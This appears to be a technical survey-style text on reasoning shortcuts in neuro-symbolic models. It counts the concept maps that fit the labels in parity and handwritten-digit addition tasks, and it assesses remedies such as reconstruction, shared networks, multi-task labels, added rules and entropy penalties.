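# Mitigation Strategies Against Reasoning Shortcuts and Their Limits

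## Parity of three bits: reconstruction and separate processing of objects

The parity of a string of bits is 0 if the string contains an even number of ones and 1 if it contains an odd number. For three bits, the rule is y = g₁ ⊕ g₂ ⊕ g₃, where ⊕ is exclusive or. A neuro-symbolic model combines a neural network with fixed logical rules. In the neuro-symbolic version of this task, a network called the concept extractor takes an input that encodes the three true bits and outputs three bits, the concepts, which the fixed parity rule turns into a label. Training compares only this label with the true one, so the extractor can learn a reasoning shortcut, in which it gets individual bits wrong but still fits every training example because its mistakes don't change the parity.

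Three-bit parity is a toy task, but it is useful because it is small enough that we can count every shortcut by hand, both before and after applying a mitigation strategy, a change to the training or the network meant to prevent shortcuts.

### Counting the maps that fit the labels

Three bits have eight combinations, four with even parity (000, 011, 101, 110) and four with odd parity (001, 010, 100, 111). A concept map α gives the combination that the extractor outputs for each true combination, and the intended α is the identity. Each true combination can map to any of the eight, so there are 8⁸ = 16,777,216 possible maps.

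How many of them fit the labels perfectly? Marconato, Teso and Passerini (2023), in *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, derive the number for DeepProbLog (DPL), a method that does exact probabilistic inference over the rules. Write S_y for the set of concept combinations to which the rule assigns label y. DPL computes the probability of a label by adding up the probabilities of its compatible combinations:

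p(y | x) = Σ p(c | x), summed over all c in S_y

Training maximises the logarithm of this sum. The sum reaches its maximum of 1 only if the extractor puts no probability at all on combinations outside S_y. A map α is therefore optimal exactly when it sends every true combination g to some member of the set that g itself belongs to. There are |S_y| such members to choose from, the choice for one g does not constrain the choice for another, and each set contains |S_y| different g's. Multiplying the options gives

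number of optimal maps = ∏ |S_y|^|S_y|, over all labels y

For three-bit parity, four combinations are even and four are odd, so 4⁴ × 4⁴ = 65,536 maps are consistent with the labels. This is only one in 256 of all possible maps, but it still includes 65,535 shortcuts besides the identity. The derivation already assumes noiseless labels and training data that cover all eight combinations, so collecting more examples cannot reduce this number. By the same formula, labels alone determine the concepts only if each label is compatible with a single combination.

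One of the 65,535 shortcuts maps all four even combinations to 000 and all four odd ones to 001. The first two output bits are then always 0, and the third is a copy of the label. This is a collapse shortcut, since it merges different true concepts. Another shortcut swaps 000 with 011 and leaves the other six combinations in place. This is a relabelling shortcut, since the outputs still distinguish all eight inputs but two of them have the wrong names.

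Probabilistic extractors generally add further optima. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, prove that any mixture of optimal concept distributions is also optimal for probabilistic methods. However, DPL cannot express every mixture because it treats the concepts as independent given the input. On parity, this restriction rules out any further optima. If three bits are independent and any of them is uncertain, their parity is uncertain too. A DPL model that predicts parity with certainty must therefore be certain of every bit, so the 65,536 maps are its only optima on these eight inputs.

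Switching to either of two other standard methods does not change the number of deterministic shortcuts. Semantic Loss (SL) adds a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability that the extractor places on compatible combinations. Logic Tensor Networks (LTN) replace the rule with a fuzzy-logic formula whose degree of truth lies between 0 and 1, and penalise any shortfall from 1. Marconato and colleagues show in the same study that, when the extractor is certain of its outputs, the objectives of all three methods reach their best value on the same maps.

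### Reconstruction

The collapse shortcut above loses information because the inputs 000, 011, 101 and 110 all produce the output 000. Reconstruction discourages this by adding a second network, a decoder, that tries to rebuild the input from the extractor's output, and penalising the model when the rebuilding fails.

An image also contains things that the concepts do not cover, such as the slant of a handwritten digit, and the decoder needs those as well. The extractor therefore outputs a second set of continuous variables z, meant for style, next to the concepts c. The loss for an input x is

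R(x) = − E[ log p_ψ(x | c, z) ], with c drawn from p_θ(c | x) and z from p_θ(z | x)

Here θ are the extractor's parameters and ψ are the decoder's. The loss is small when the decoder assigns high probability to the original input. The loss uses no concept annotation, and training adds it to the label objective with a weight.

Suppose the style variables carry only style, and α maps two different true combinations g′ and g″ to the same output c. The decoder must predict the true combination from c, and it cannot give probability 1 to both. If g′ and g″ are equally frequent, the best it can do is give each probability one half, for a loss of log 2 ≈ 0.69 on every such example. Perfect reconstruction therefore requires α to be one-to-one on the combinations in the training data. Any one-to-one map is also sufficient, because the decoder can learn to invert it.

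To count the maps that remain, Marconato, Teso and Passerini repeat the earlier argument without replacement. The first even combination has four possible outputs, the second has three, then two, then one, and the odd combinations work the same way, which gives 4! × 4! = 576 maps. Reconstruction removes all 64,960 collapse shortcuts but none of the 575 relabelling shortcuts, because the decoder has no access to the intended names. If the extractor writes 011 for 000, the decoder learns to read 011 as 000, and the loss is as low as with the correct names.

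The same short paper includes a small experiment of this kind. One multilayer network encodes the true bits into concepts and a second decodes them, with DPL on top. The model was trained once on the labels alone and once with the reconstruction term. Both runs reached an optimum but learned the wrong bits. The experiment is only an illustration, since the paper gives one confusion matrix for each setting and no failure rate, but the result is consistent with the odds of one intended map in 576.

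Parity on raw bits is also the easiest case for reconstruction, because the input has no style. For images, the guarantee (Proposition 6 in Marconato and colleagues' larger study) needs two assumptions. First, the true concepts and the style must determine the image through an invertible function. Second, the networks must keep concepts and style separate, so c may depend only on the true concepts and z only on the true style, and the decoder must recover the concepts from c alone and the style from z alone.

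The argument depends mostly on the second assumption, which nothing in the loss enforces. With images of bits as inputs, if z has any spare capacity, the extractor can still follow the collapse map, outputting 000 for every even image and storing the actual bits in z. The decoder then rebuilds the image perfectly and the loss reaches its minimum, but the shortcut remains. Making z small may prevent this for clean digits on a black background. But a street photograph has lighting, weather, texture and dozens of irrelevant objects, and a z large enough to encode them can also encode a few concepts. A smaller z makes perfect reconstruction impossible, so the one-to-one argument, which assumes perfect reconstruction, no longer applies. A traffic light also fills only a small part of a frame, so a decoder can come close to its best loss while getting the light wrong. Marconato and colleagues themselves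 note that minimising the loss "can be non-trivial in practice, especially for complex inputs". Their tests on driving scenes include entropy and concept labels but no reconstruction. On digit data with missing combinations, discussed in the section on even and odd digits, reconstruction did poorly even though the images were simple.

### One network per bit, or one for all

So far the extractor could use all three input bits to determine its three outputs jointly. A map that sends 011 to 000 and 010 to 111 requires this, because the first output bit changes although the first input bit does not. Architectural disentanglement rules out such maps by having the network process each object separately. The distribution over concepts then factorises as p(c | g) = ∏ p(c_j | g_j), and α splits into one map per object.

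For a single bit there are only four such maps: keep it, flip it, always output 0, or always output 1. With a separate network for each of the three bits, the number of candidates falls from 16,777,216 to 4³ = 64. Changing g₁ while holding g₂ and g₃ fixed changes the true parity, so the output parity must change too. Only α₁ can cause that change, so α₁(0) ≠ α₁(1), which rules out the constant maps. The same holds for the other two bits, so each network either keeps its bit or flips it. Each flip changes the parity, so the number of flips must be even. Four maps remain: the identity and the three that flip exactly two bits.

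If a single network processes all three bits in turn, it flips either all of them or none. Flipping all three changes the parity, so the labels rule it out and leave only the identity. Two training examples are enough to show this, without concept labels or a decoder. The example 000 with label 0 gives α(0) ⊕ α(0) ⊕ α(0) = 0, so α(0) = 0. The example 001 with label 1 then gives 0 ⊕ 0 ⊕ α(1) = 1, so α(1) = 1.

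This success depends on having three bits. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026) work through the two-bit version in their survey *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*. A shared network that maps every 0 to 1 and every 1 to 0 turns (g₁, g₂) into (1 − g₁, 1 − g₂). The two flips cancel, so parity stays the same in all four cases. For example, 00 becomes 11 and 01 becomes 10. The flip therefore fits the labels as well as the identity mapping does. Separate networks leave the same two solutions, so sharing the network does not help with two bits.

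| Optimal concept maps | Two bits | Three bits |
|---|---|---|
| All conceivable maps, before any labels | 256 | 16,777,216 |
| Labels only | 16 | 65,536 |
| Labels and perfect reconstruction | 4 | 576 |
| Labels, separate network per bit | 2 | 4 |
| Labels, one network for all bits | 2 | 1 |

The argument extends to any number k of bits. Separate networks leave 2^(k−1) maps, because flipping an even number of bits preserves the parity. One shared network leaves only the identity if k is odd, and the identity plus the full flip if k is even. Adding reconstruction to either design removes no maps, since all the surviving ones are already one-to-one. For two-bit parity, both remedies together therefore still can't distinguish the identity from the full flip. A later section on that task covers whether any objective without concept labels could do better.

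Disentanglement needs no annotation, but a person or an earlier processing step must identify where one object ends and the next begins, and concept j must depend on object j alone. Sharing one network also requires that all objects take values from the same vocabulary, as digits do. Pairs of digit images meet these conditions trivially, but a camera frame with 21 yes-or-no concepts about lights, lanes and obstacles does not. For such frames, Marconato and colleagues predicted all the concepts together from one feature vector for the whole frame.

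### What happened in training

The counts describe which solutions exist, but not which ones training finds. To measure that, Marconato and colleagues ran DPL, SL and LTN on two tasks whose training data included every concept combination. In three-bit parity, the models received the true bits as input instead of images. In MNIST addition, the input is a pair of handwritten digits and the label is their sum, and all 100 pairs of digits occur among 42,000 training examples. For each method and each design, they trained models from different random seeds until they had 30 with a likelihood of at least 0.95, then counted how many of those had learned a shortcut.

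| Share of near-optimal runs with a shortcut | DPL | SL | LTN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, joint extractor | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Parity, disentangled | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| MNIST addition, joint extractor | 96.7% | 82.9% | 100% |
| MNIST addition, disentangled | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Whether the "disentangled" extractor uses one network for all inputs matters, because separate networks would leave three shortcuts on parity. In the appendix's setup for addition, the joint extractor takes the two digits side by side as one image and outputs 20 numbers, ten per digit, while the disentangled one applies the same single-digit encoder to each digit and stacks the results. For parity, the appendix specifies only "a linear layer with weight ω and bias b". The accompanying equations use the same map α for all three bits, which implies a shared layer, though the paper does not state this. The results also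 suggest a shared layer, because with separate layers the three double flips would have fitted the labels too, and it would be hard to explain why 30 out of 30 runs learned the identity for three methods.

The addition figures come from the same counting as parity. A sum y between 0 and 9 has y + 1 compatible pairs, and the counts fall symmetrically for larger sums, so the product formula gives about 4.7 × 10⁷⁸ optimal maps for a joint extractor. Perfect reconstruction would cut this to roughly 10⁴⁹. One of the remaining maps swaps the left and right digits, which leaves every sum unchanged. A shared single-digit network leaves only the identity, because a pair of equal digits requires α(c) + α(c) = 2c, and hence α(c) = c. Two separate networks also leave only the identity. If α₁(a) + α₂(b) = a + b for all pairs, then 0 + 0 = 0 forces both networks to read 0 correctly, and the pairs that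 contain a 0 fix every other digit.

With joint extractors on addition, one DPL run in 30 and about one SL run in six found the right digits. If training picked at random among the 10⁷⁸ optimal maps, almost certainly none would have. Convolutional networks and gradient descent evidently favour some maps over others, so the number of optimal maps determines whether a shortcut is possible but is a poor guide to how often one occurs. On parity, with raw bits as input and a very small network, there was no sign of this helpful bias.

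The numbers cover only runs that reached the likelihood threshold, and the authors do not report how many fell short, so the experiment cannot show whether either design is harder to train or reduces label accuracy. The 82.9% for SL does not match a whole number of runs out of 30 (29 out of 35 would give it), so that cell probably has a different total. Zero shortcuts in 30 runs would, taken alone, be compatible with a true rate of up to about 10%, but the algebra also predicts the zeros, which is stronger evidence.

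### When a shared network is enough

A shared network avoids reasoning shortcuts on three-bit parity and addition, but not on two-bit parity. In 2023, Wang and colleagues gave a general condition for this design, which applies one classifier to each of k objects and uses a known rule to turn the k outputs into a single label. Marconato and colleagues describe the result in their survey. The rule is *k-unambiguous* if, for any two different values c and c′, it gives one label when all k objects have value c and a different label when they all have value c′.

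A task passes the test if no two equal-valued inputs have the same label. Addition of two digits passes because its labels for these inputs, 0, 2, 4, …, 18, are all different. Two-bit parity fails because 0 ⊕ 0 and 1 ⊕ 1 both equal 0. Three-bit parity passes because 000 has label 0 and 111 has label 1, which agrees with the count.

The reward for passing is a bound on the errors in the concepts. Define the label risk as the probability that the rule, applied to the predicted concepts, gives the wrong label, and the concept risk as the expected fraction of objects that the classifier misreads. If the rule is k-unambiguous, then as the label risk goes to zero

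concept risk ≤ O( label risk^(1/k) )

If the rule is ambiguous, a classifier can have a label risk of 0 and a concept risk of 1, as it does when it flips both bits in two-bit parity.

A rough argument explains the k-th root in the bound. Suppose the classifier misreads a fraction r of the objects with value c, always as c′. If the objects in an input are drawn independently, an input with k objects of value c has all of them misread with probability r^k, and by unambiguity the predicted label is then wrong. The label risk is therefore at least of the order of r^k, so r is at most of the order of the k-th root of the label risk. The bound loosens quickly as objects are added. Ignoring constants, a label risk of 1% allows a concept risk of the order of 10% with two objects and 20% with three.

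Wang and colleagues also give an upper bound on the number of labelled examples needed for a concept risk below ε. Apart from logarithmic factors, the bound grows as 1/ε^k, where k is the number of objects, so halving ε multiplies it by about four with two objects and by about eight with three. The bound applies when some classifier in the chosen family fits the labels perfectly and the family has a limited Natarajan dimension, a standard measure of complexity for classifiers with more than two classes.

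The counts apply only to models exactly at the optimum, while the bound also covers models that stop slightly short of it, as real ones do, like the runs with a likelihood of 0.95 above. But the condition is stricter than a given data set may need, because it is meant to protect against any distribution of the objects. Consider two bits and the rule "the label is 1 if the first bit is 1 and the second is 0". The rule is ambiguous because both 00 and 11 have label 0. If all four combinations occur in training, however, a shared network has no shortcut, since flipping the bits would turn 01 into 10 and get its label wrong, and a constant output could never produce label 1. A shortcut arises only when the data are lopsided. For example, if every object in training were a 0, a classifier that always answered 1 would get every label right but every object wrong.

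Biased training data can also invalidate a favorable result. The argument for the bound relies on inputs whose objects all have the same value, which independent draws supply. If a training set for addition contains no pairs of equal digits, the argument does not apply. The set of even and odd digits in a later section is an example, and shortcuts return there even though the rule is addition and the network is shared.

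Later work has moved from a sufficient condition towards exact criteria. According to the survey, He and Li proved in 2025 that a task is learnable if and only if a constraint problem derived from it has a single solution. Otherwise, the disagreement among the solutions determines how large the concept error can remain with unlimited data. In two-bit parity with a shared network, the two solutions disagree on every bit, which is the worst possible case. Takemura and colleagues (2026) identified a necessary condition that is easier to check, that swapping two concept values never turns one valid map into another. Two-bit parity fails this condition too, because swapping 0 and 1 turns the identity into the flip. A task that meets the condition may still have shortcuts. Wang and colleagues' bound has not yet been extended to extractors that do not process objects separately, which the survey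 lists as an open problem.

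## Sum and product of digits: training on several tasks at once

When a training set for addition contains all 100 pairs of digits, a shared network must read every digit correctly to get the sums right. With only a few of the pairs, it can misread digits and still produce the correct sums. Multi-task training rules out some of these misreadings by adding a second label for the same images, such as the product of the digits, which the model must predict from the same concepts using a second rule. Writing an extra rule by hand and adding better-chosen training pairs work in a similar way, and one condition applies to all three methods.

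### Why several tasks act as one

Let β_t be the rule of task t, which turns a combination of concepts into that task's label. The training objective adds up the log-likelihoods of the T tasks:

log p(y₁ | x) + … + log p(y_T | x)

As with a single label, a concept map α is optimal exactly when it gets every training label right:

β_t(α(g)) = β_t(g), for every task t and every combination g in the support

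where the support is the set of concept combinations that occur in training. A single task whose knowledge is the conjunction of all T rules has the same condition. Marconato and colleagues prove this as Proposition 4 of their 2023 study. The proof adds one assumption to those for a single task, that all the tasks share the same concepts with the same frequencies.

Each new task adds conditions, so the number of optimal maps cannot increase. Training on the sums of all 100 digit pairs leaves a joint extractor about 4.7 × 10⁷⁸ optimal maps. The sum and product of two numbers determine them up to order, so with both labels the extractor can only confuse (a, b) with (b, a). Each of the 45 sets of two unequal digits then allows four maps, which leaves 4⁴⁵ ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁷ in total. This is about fifty orders of magnitude fewer, but still too many to identify the correct map without a shared network.

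### Two pairs and a choice of second label

A small example in the survey by Marconato and colleagues shows how much the choice of the second task matters. The training set has two kinds of input, a 4 followed by a 5 (sum 9) and a 3 followed by a 2 (sum 5). One shared network reads each digit separately and can output any digit from 0 to 9.

The sum 9 requires α(4) + α(5) = 9, which has ten solutions, from 0 + 9 to 9 + 0. The sum 5 requires α(3) + α(2) = 5, which has six. No digit occurs in both pairs, so the choices are independent and 60 maps fit the labels. (The count ignores the six digits that never occur in training, which could go anywhere.)

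Suppose the model must also predict whether the first digit is larger than the second. The answer is no for 4 and 5, which leaves five of the ten solutions, and yes for 3 and 2, which leaves three of the six. This leaves 15 maps. One of them changes 2 to 1, 3 to 4, 4 to 3 and 5 to 6. It gives the correct sums, 3 + 6 = 9 and 4 + 1 = 5, and gets both comparisons right.

The product is a much better second label. Two numbers with sum 9 and product 20 must be 4 and 5, and two numbers with sum 5 and product 6 must be 2 and 3. But neither label depends on the order of the digits, so a network that reads every 4 as a 5 and every 5 as a 4 still gets 9 and 20. The same holds for swapping 2 and 3. Four maps therefore remain: the identity, the swap of 4 and 5, the swap of 2 and 3, and both swaps. Marconato and colleagues mistakenly state in the survey that sum and product leave only the identity here.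 Reconstruction would not rule out the swaps, because all four maps are one-to-one.

The comparison removes fewer maps than the product, but, unlike the sum and product, it depends on the order of the digits. Training on all three labels leaves only the identity, since α(4) must be smaller than α(5) and α(3) larger than α(2). Adding a third training pair, a 2 followed by a 4 with sum 6 and product 8, also leaves only the identity, without a third task. The sum and product labels on the first two pairs already restrict α(2) to 2 or 3 and α(4) to 4 or 5, and of the four possible sums only 2 + 4 equals 6. The swaps had survived because 4 and 5 occurred only with each other, as did 2 and 3.

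| Training labels | Shared network | Joint extractor |
|---|---|---|
| Sums of (4,5) and (3,2) | 60 | 60 |
| Same pairs, sum and comparison | 15 | 15 |
| Same pairs, sum and product | 4 | 4 |
| Same pairs, sum, product and comparison | 1 | 1 |
| Sum and product, with (2,4) added | 1 | 8 |
| Sums only, with (2,4) added | 6 | 420 |
| Sums only, with (5,5) and (5,3) added | 1 | 4,860 |

The numbers count the optimal maps on the inputs that occur in training. A joint extractor can treat every pair of digits as a separate case, so learning to read 2 correctly in one pair does not ensure that it reads 2 correctly in another. Extra labels help such an extractor, but extra pairs only add inputs that it can get wrong.

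### The MNIST-AddMul experiment

Marconato and colleagues tested the idea in the 2023 study on a data set they call MNIST-AddMul. Its 1,680 training examples cover three pairs of handwritten digits, (0,1), (0,2) and (1,3), with sums 1, 2 and 4 and products 0, 0 and 3. A single network reads each digit. They trained DPL, SL and LTN on the sum alone, on the product alone and on both, ten times each. They scored labels and concepts by F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that combines the share of a class's examples the model finds with how often it is right when it names that class.

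| Training labels | DPL: label / concept F1 | SL: label / concept F1 | LTN: label / concept F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum only | 68.1 / 0.0 | 99.5 / 0.0 | 67.4 / 0.0 |
| Product only | 100.0 / 37.6 | 100.0 / 76.1 | 98.1 / 78.1 |
| Sum and product | 100.0 / 99.8 | 100.0 / 99.8 | 98.3 / 98.3 |

The sums allow exactly two maps: the identity, and one that reads 0 as 1, 1 as 0, 2 as 1 and 3 as 4, which gives 1 + 0 = 1, 1 + 1 = 2 and 0 + 4 = 4. The second map gets every digit wrong, which fits a concept F1 of 0. Since the other map is correct, an average of 0 for all three methods is striking, and here the tendencies of the network and the optimiser work against the intended solution. For DPL and LTN, though, the zero is partly because they failed to train properly. Their label F1 of about 68 means they did not fit the sums, and the confusion matrices show that they could not predict the digit 3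 either.

The product labels determine only the digit 0. Since α(1) × α(3) = 3, those two digits must be 1 and 3 in some order, and α(0) must be 0 because α(1) is not. The digit 2 occurs only next to a 0, so any value predicted for it gives the right product. With ten possible outputs for 2, 20 maps fit the labels (the study's appendix counts eight, allowing only four values for 2). The confusion matrices match this. SL and LTN never predicted the digit 2, and a concept F1 in the high seventies is about what three correct digits out of four would give. DPL read only the 0 correctly.

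Only the identity map fits both the sum and product labels, because the wrong map that fits the sums turns the pair (0,2) into (1,1), whose product is 1 instead of 0. When trained on both tasks, all three methods found the intended digits, and label F1 was as high as in the best single-task runs. This is a clean success, but the data contained only three pairs and the digits 0 to 3, so the scores do not cover the digits 4 to 9.

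### Adding rules by hand

An extra rule can also constrain the concepts directly, without any new label. Marconato and colleagues illustrate this in the survey with a car that must stop for a pedestrian or a red light. Because either one requires a stop, a model can mistake one for the other and still stop at the right times. They propose adding a rule that a red and a green light never shine together. If the training data include pedestrians crossing at a green light, the model can no longer call such a pedestrian a red light, because it would then report red and green at once.

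However, the added rule covers only one direction of the error. A model that reads a red light as a pedestrian violates neither rule, since a pedestrian is also a reason to stop. Anyone editing the rules has to find such gaps one by one and know the domain well enough to close them with true rules.

Sometimes the knowledge can't be edited. In digit addition, it is the definition of addition, and changing it would produce a different operation. In other applications, no expert may be available, or a rule strict enough to exclude the wrong concepts may also exclude the intended ones. The survey lists no experiment with hand-edited rules on any of the benchmarks it compares, so there is no evidence yet on how well hand-editing works in training.

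### Adding training pairs

The same condition gets stricter as the support grows. In the survey's example, adding the pairs (5,5) and (5,3) removes every shortcut even when training uses only sums. The sum 5 + 5 = 10 forces α(5) = 5. This fixes α(4) through the sum 9 and α(3) through the sum 8, and α(2) then follows from the sum 5.

A graph with each digit as a point and each training pair as a line between two points shows which pairs are worth adding. If the network reads one digit 1 too high, it must read the digits joined to it 1 too low to keep the sums correct, the next ones 1 too high, and so on. Along an open chain, only the limits of 0 and 9 can prevent this. The pairs in MNIST-AddMul form the chain 2–0–1–3, and the shortcut is this shift by 1. On a closed loop with an odd number of lines, the error returns to its starting point with the opposite sign, so it must be zero. A pair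 of equal digits is the shortest such loop. Sums therefore determine every digit that a chain of pairs connects to an odd loop. The pair (5,5) plus one pair of 5 with each other digit is enough for all ten digits, which takes ten kinds of pair instead of 100.

More pairs cannot help if the support is already complete, as it was for three-bit parity. Suppose the label is only the last digit of the sum. Even with all 100 pairs, a shared network may add 5 to every digit, drop the tens, and still predict every label correctly, because the two errors add up to 10. Adding the last digit of the product as a second label rules this out, since 1 × 1 would become 6 × 6 = 36 and give 6 instead of 1. In other domains, more data may be unavailable because the missing combinations do not exist or are too dangerous or rare to collect.

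### Rules and constraints in one matrix

The counts do not show whether training will find the right map when the rules permit only that map. Takemura and Inoue (2026) studied this in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* by adding rules step by step to a biased addition task. They also proposed their own way of connecting a network to rules.

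Their method works with atoms, which are statements that are either true or false, such as "the images show a 2 and a 3" or "the sum is 5". A vector w holds a truth value between 0 and 1 for each atom and for its negation. The matrix Q has a row for each rule, with a 1 in the column of every condition of that rule, and the matrix D records which atom each rule concludes. One formula then gives the degree h to which the rules derive each atom:

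h = min(1, D(1 − min(1, Q(1 − w))))

The product Q(1 − w) adds up how far a rule's conditions fall short of being true. If a rule has two conditions with truth values 0.9 and 0.8, the shortfall is 0.3, so the conditions together have truth value 0.7. D passes this value to the rule's conclusion. Training compares h with the known labels.

A constraint forbids something and has no conclusion, so it doesn't fit this format directly. Takemura and Inoue therefore rewrite "a and b must not both hold" as the rule z ← a ∧ b ∧ ¬z, where z is an extra atom with the fixed target 0. If the network makes a and b true, the formula gives z a high value, and the loss rises. Rules and constraints can then share one matrix. The authors say this saves storage, but by the dimensions they give, the single matrix has slightly more entries than the two it replaces. They expect the one-to-one match between network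 outputs and atoms to help against shortcuts, because violating a constraint then directly corrects the output responsible.

The main test uses MNIST-Half, with the training sums 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. If the network may only answer 0 to 4, three ways of reading the digits fit these sums, including one that reads 2 as 3, 3 as 2 and 4 as 3. Case 2 adds 0 + 2 = 2. Case 3 adds 0 + 3 = 3 to that, Case 4 adds 0 + 4 = 4 instead, and Case 5 includes all of them. The table gives the percentage of test digits read correctly, averaged over ten runs. NeurASP is an existing system that couples a network to a solver for logic programs.

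| Digit accuracy (%) | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Case 4 | Case 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPL | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| SL | 19.1 | 19.1 | 19.4 | 23.2 | 27.1 |
| LTN | 19.1 | 19.1 | 19.1 | 19.1 | 19.1 |
| NeurASP | 41.1 | 97.4 | 91.7 | 99.4 | 99.3 |
| Matrix method | 41.1 | 68.3 | 80.1 | 81.8 | 99.5 |

In the MNIST test set, 0s and 1s make up 41% of the images of digits 0 to 4, so a score of 41.1% in Case 1 matches a model that reads 0 and 1 correctly and misreads every 2, 3 and 4, as both of the wrong maps do. From Case 2 on, the sums determine all five digits, because 0 + 2 = 2 fixes the 2, which in turn fixes the 3 and the 4. The matrix method still reached only 68.3% in Case 2 and needed all the redundant sums of Case 5 to reach 99.5%. Its errors in Cases 2 to 4 come from training, and the extra sums evidently helped the optimiser even though they were no longer needed to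 determine the digits.

The comparison with DPL, SL and LTN is harder to trust. A DPL model that fits the label of 0 + 0 = 0 has to read 0 correctly, which alone would give it 19%. DPL scored 0.2%, so it cannot have fitted the labels, and its failure is not a reasoning shortcut. A shared-network DPL also learned every digit in the full addition task. LTN's constant 19.1% is what a network scores by giving the same answer for every image. The rules are also in doubt. In the paper's worked example, the constraint for a sum of 5 requires a 2 followed by a 3, although addition also allows pairs such as 1 + 4 and 3 + 2. Constraints of that kind reveal the digits and so amount to concept labels.

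In another experiment, Takemura and Inoue removed all labels for the digit 6 and instead supplied the rule that if an image rotated by 180 degrees looks like a 9, the original is a 6. A network can satisfy this rule by never classifying a rotated image as a 9, without learning anything about 6s. DPL, SL and NeurASP did this on MNIST and recognised none of the 6s, while LTN recognised 7.8%. The matrix method recognised 92.3%, and DeepStochLog, which builds on probabilistic grammars, recognised 97.7%. When 9 was the missing digit, the matrix method fell to 65.6% and DeepStochLog stayed at 96.2%. On USPS, another collection of handwritten digits, the matrix method recognised only 42.4% of the 6s and 19.4% of the 9s.

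The authors attribute the gain to outputs that must be either true or false. But a definite answer other than 9 also satisfies the rule, and NeurASP, which also has one output per atom, failed completely. They concede that such outputs are not enough on their own. The bounded sums in the formula also reduce accuracy on ordinary addition, where the method read 88.5% of digits correctly, compared with 91.7% for a variant that multiplies truth values. All of the experiments use handwritten digits and rules without variables.

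### What the extra labels cost

Multi-task training needs labels for every task. In MNIST-AddMul this saves less work than it seems to, because the sum and product of two digits together determine the digits, apart from their order. By the shortcut count, fewer labels would be enough, since the sums allow only one shortcut and a product label for either (0,2) or (1,3) excludes it. The study labelled all three pairs and did not test this. Multi-task training saves work mainly when the second label already exists for another purpose or is easier to provide than concept labels.

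Choosing the tasks is also difficult. For digits, a few lines of algebra show that sum and product need a third pair, but the survey's own example got this wrong. With dozens of concepts, nobody can work out the necessary tasks by hand. Programs exist that check whether a given set of rules suffices (see the section on the four-symbol puzzle), but they don't propose new tasks. In the survey, Marconato and colleagues sketch a naive procedure in which a program generates candidate rules and counts how many shortcuts each one would leave. This would take a great deal of computation and require the true concepts of the training examples, which are the annotations that multi-task training is meant to replace.

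## Even and odd digits: entropy, smoothing and combined remedies

MNIST-EvenOdd is an addition task in which using the same network to read both digits isn't enough to prevent shortcuts. The label is the sum of two handwritten digits, but only 16 of the 100 possible pairs occur in training, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd ones. Marconato and colleagues (2023) used 6,720 such examples to test reconstruction, an entropy term and a few concept labels, alone and in every combination.

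### Thirty-six ways to read the digits

The even pairs give the sums 0 + 6 = 6, 2 + 8 = 10, 4 + 6 = 10 and 4 + 8 = 12. The odd pairs give 1 + 5 = 6, 3 + 7 = 10, 1 + 9 = 10 and 3 + 9 = 12. Each pair occurs in both orders. As in MNIST-AddMul, the pairs form open chains, here 0–6–4–8–2 and 5–1–9–3–7, along which errors alternate in sign. If the network reads 4 too high by s, it must also read 0 and 2 too high by s, and 6 and 8 too low by s. Every reading must lie between 0 and 9, so s can be any whole number from 0 to 5. Similarly, the network can read 1 and 3 too high by t and 5, 7 and 9 too low by t, with t from 0 to 5. The two chains share no digit, so 6 × 6 = 36 maps fit every sum.

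In the appendix, Marconato and colleagues count 7 × 7 = 49 maps, but their own equations give 36. They also reject any map that reads 8 as 3, although this happens at s = 5, where the even digits turn into odd ones without changing any sum. The table shows this exchange and one of the two maps that use only three digits.

| True digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
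| Exchange (s = t = 5) | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Three digits (s = 2, t = 3) | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

Under the exchange, 4 + 8 = 12 becomes 9 + 3 = 12, and 1 + 5 = 6 becomes 6 + 0 = 6. The error only shows on pairs outside the training set, such as a 0 followed by a 1, for which the model would predict 5 + 6 = 11.

The network misreads all five even digits whenever s is above 0, and all five odd digits whenever t is above 0. A model that fits the sums therefore gets each group either completely right or completely wrong. Each digit is misread by 30 of the 36 maps. More examples of the same pairs cannot help, according to the single-solution criterion in *A learnability analysis on neuro-symbolic learning* (He and Li, 2025).

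Reconstruction rules out most of these maps in theory. The decoder in the experiment receives the concepts of both digits together, so it can tell apart two digits assigned the same concept if their partners differ. Four of the 36 maps meet this criterion. If every digit must have its own concept, only the identity and the exchange remain.

### Entropy over a batch

The entropy term penalises a network that uses only a few of the available concepts. Manhaeve and colleagues reported in 2021 that it improved the concepts DPL learned. For k concepts, where concept i has m_i possible values, the term is

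1 − (1/k) Σ H(p̄_i), with H(p̄_i) = − Σ p̄_i(c) log p̄_i(c) / log m_i

Here p̄_i is the average of the network's predicted distributions for concept i over all inputs. Training estimates this average from a batch. Dividing by log m_i keeps H between 0 and 1. The term is 0 if the network uses all values equally often and 1 if it always predicts the same value.

In a batch that contains each of the 16 training pairs once, the digits 0, 2, 5 and 7 occur once in each position and the other six occur twice.

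| Network's behaviour on the batch | Entropy term |
|---|---|
| Predicts the same digit for every image | 1.00 |
| Uses only 2, 4 and 6, as in the table above | 0.58 |
| Reads every digit correctly | 0.02 |
| Exchanges even and odd digits | 0.02 |
| Gives every digit a probability of 10% on every image | 0.00 |

The map with three digits predicts 2, 4 and 6 with frequencies of 1/8, 3/8 and 1/2, and its term is far higher than that of the correct reading. Adding the term to the label objective therefore discourages collapse. Of the 36 maps that fit the sums, the identity and the exchange have the lowest term, because every other map leaves at least one digit unused and so has a term of at least 0.05.

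These two maps are tied at every weight on the term. The exchange swaps 0 with 5, 1 with 6, 2 with 7, 3 with 8 and 4 with 9, and the two digits in each swap are equally frequent. The term depends only on how often the network uses each name, so these wrong names don't change its value.

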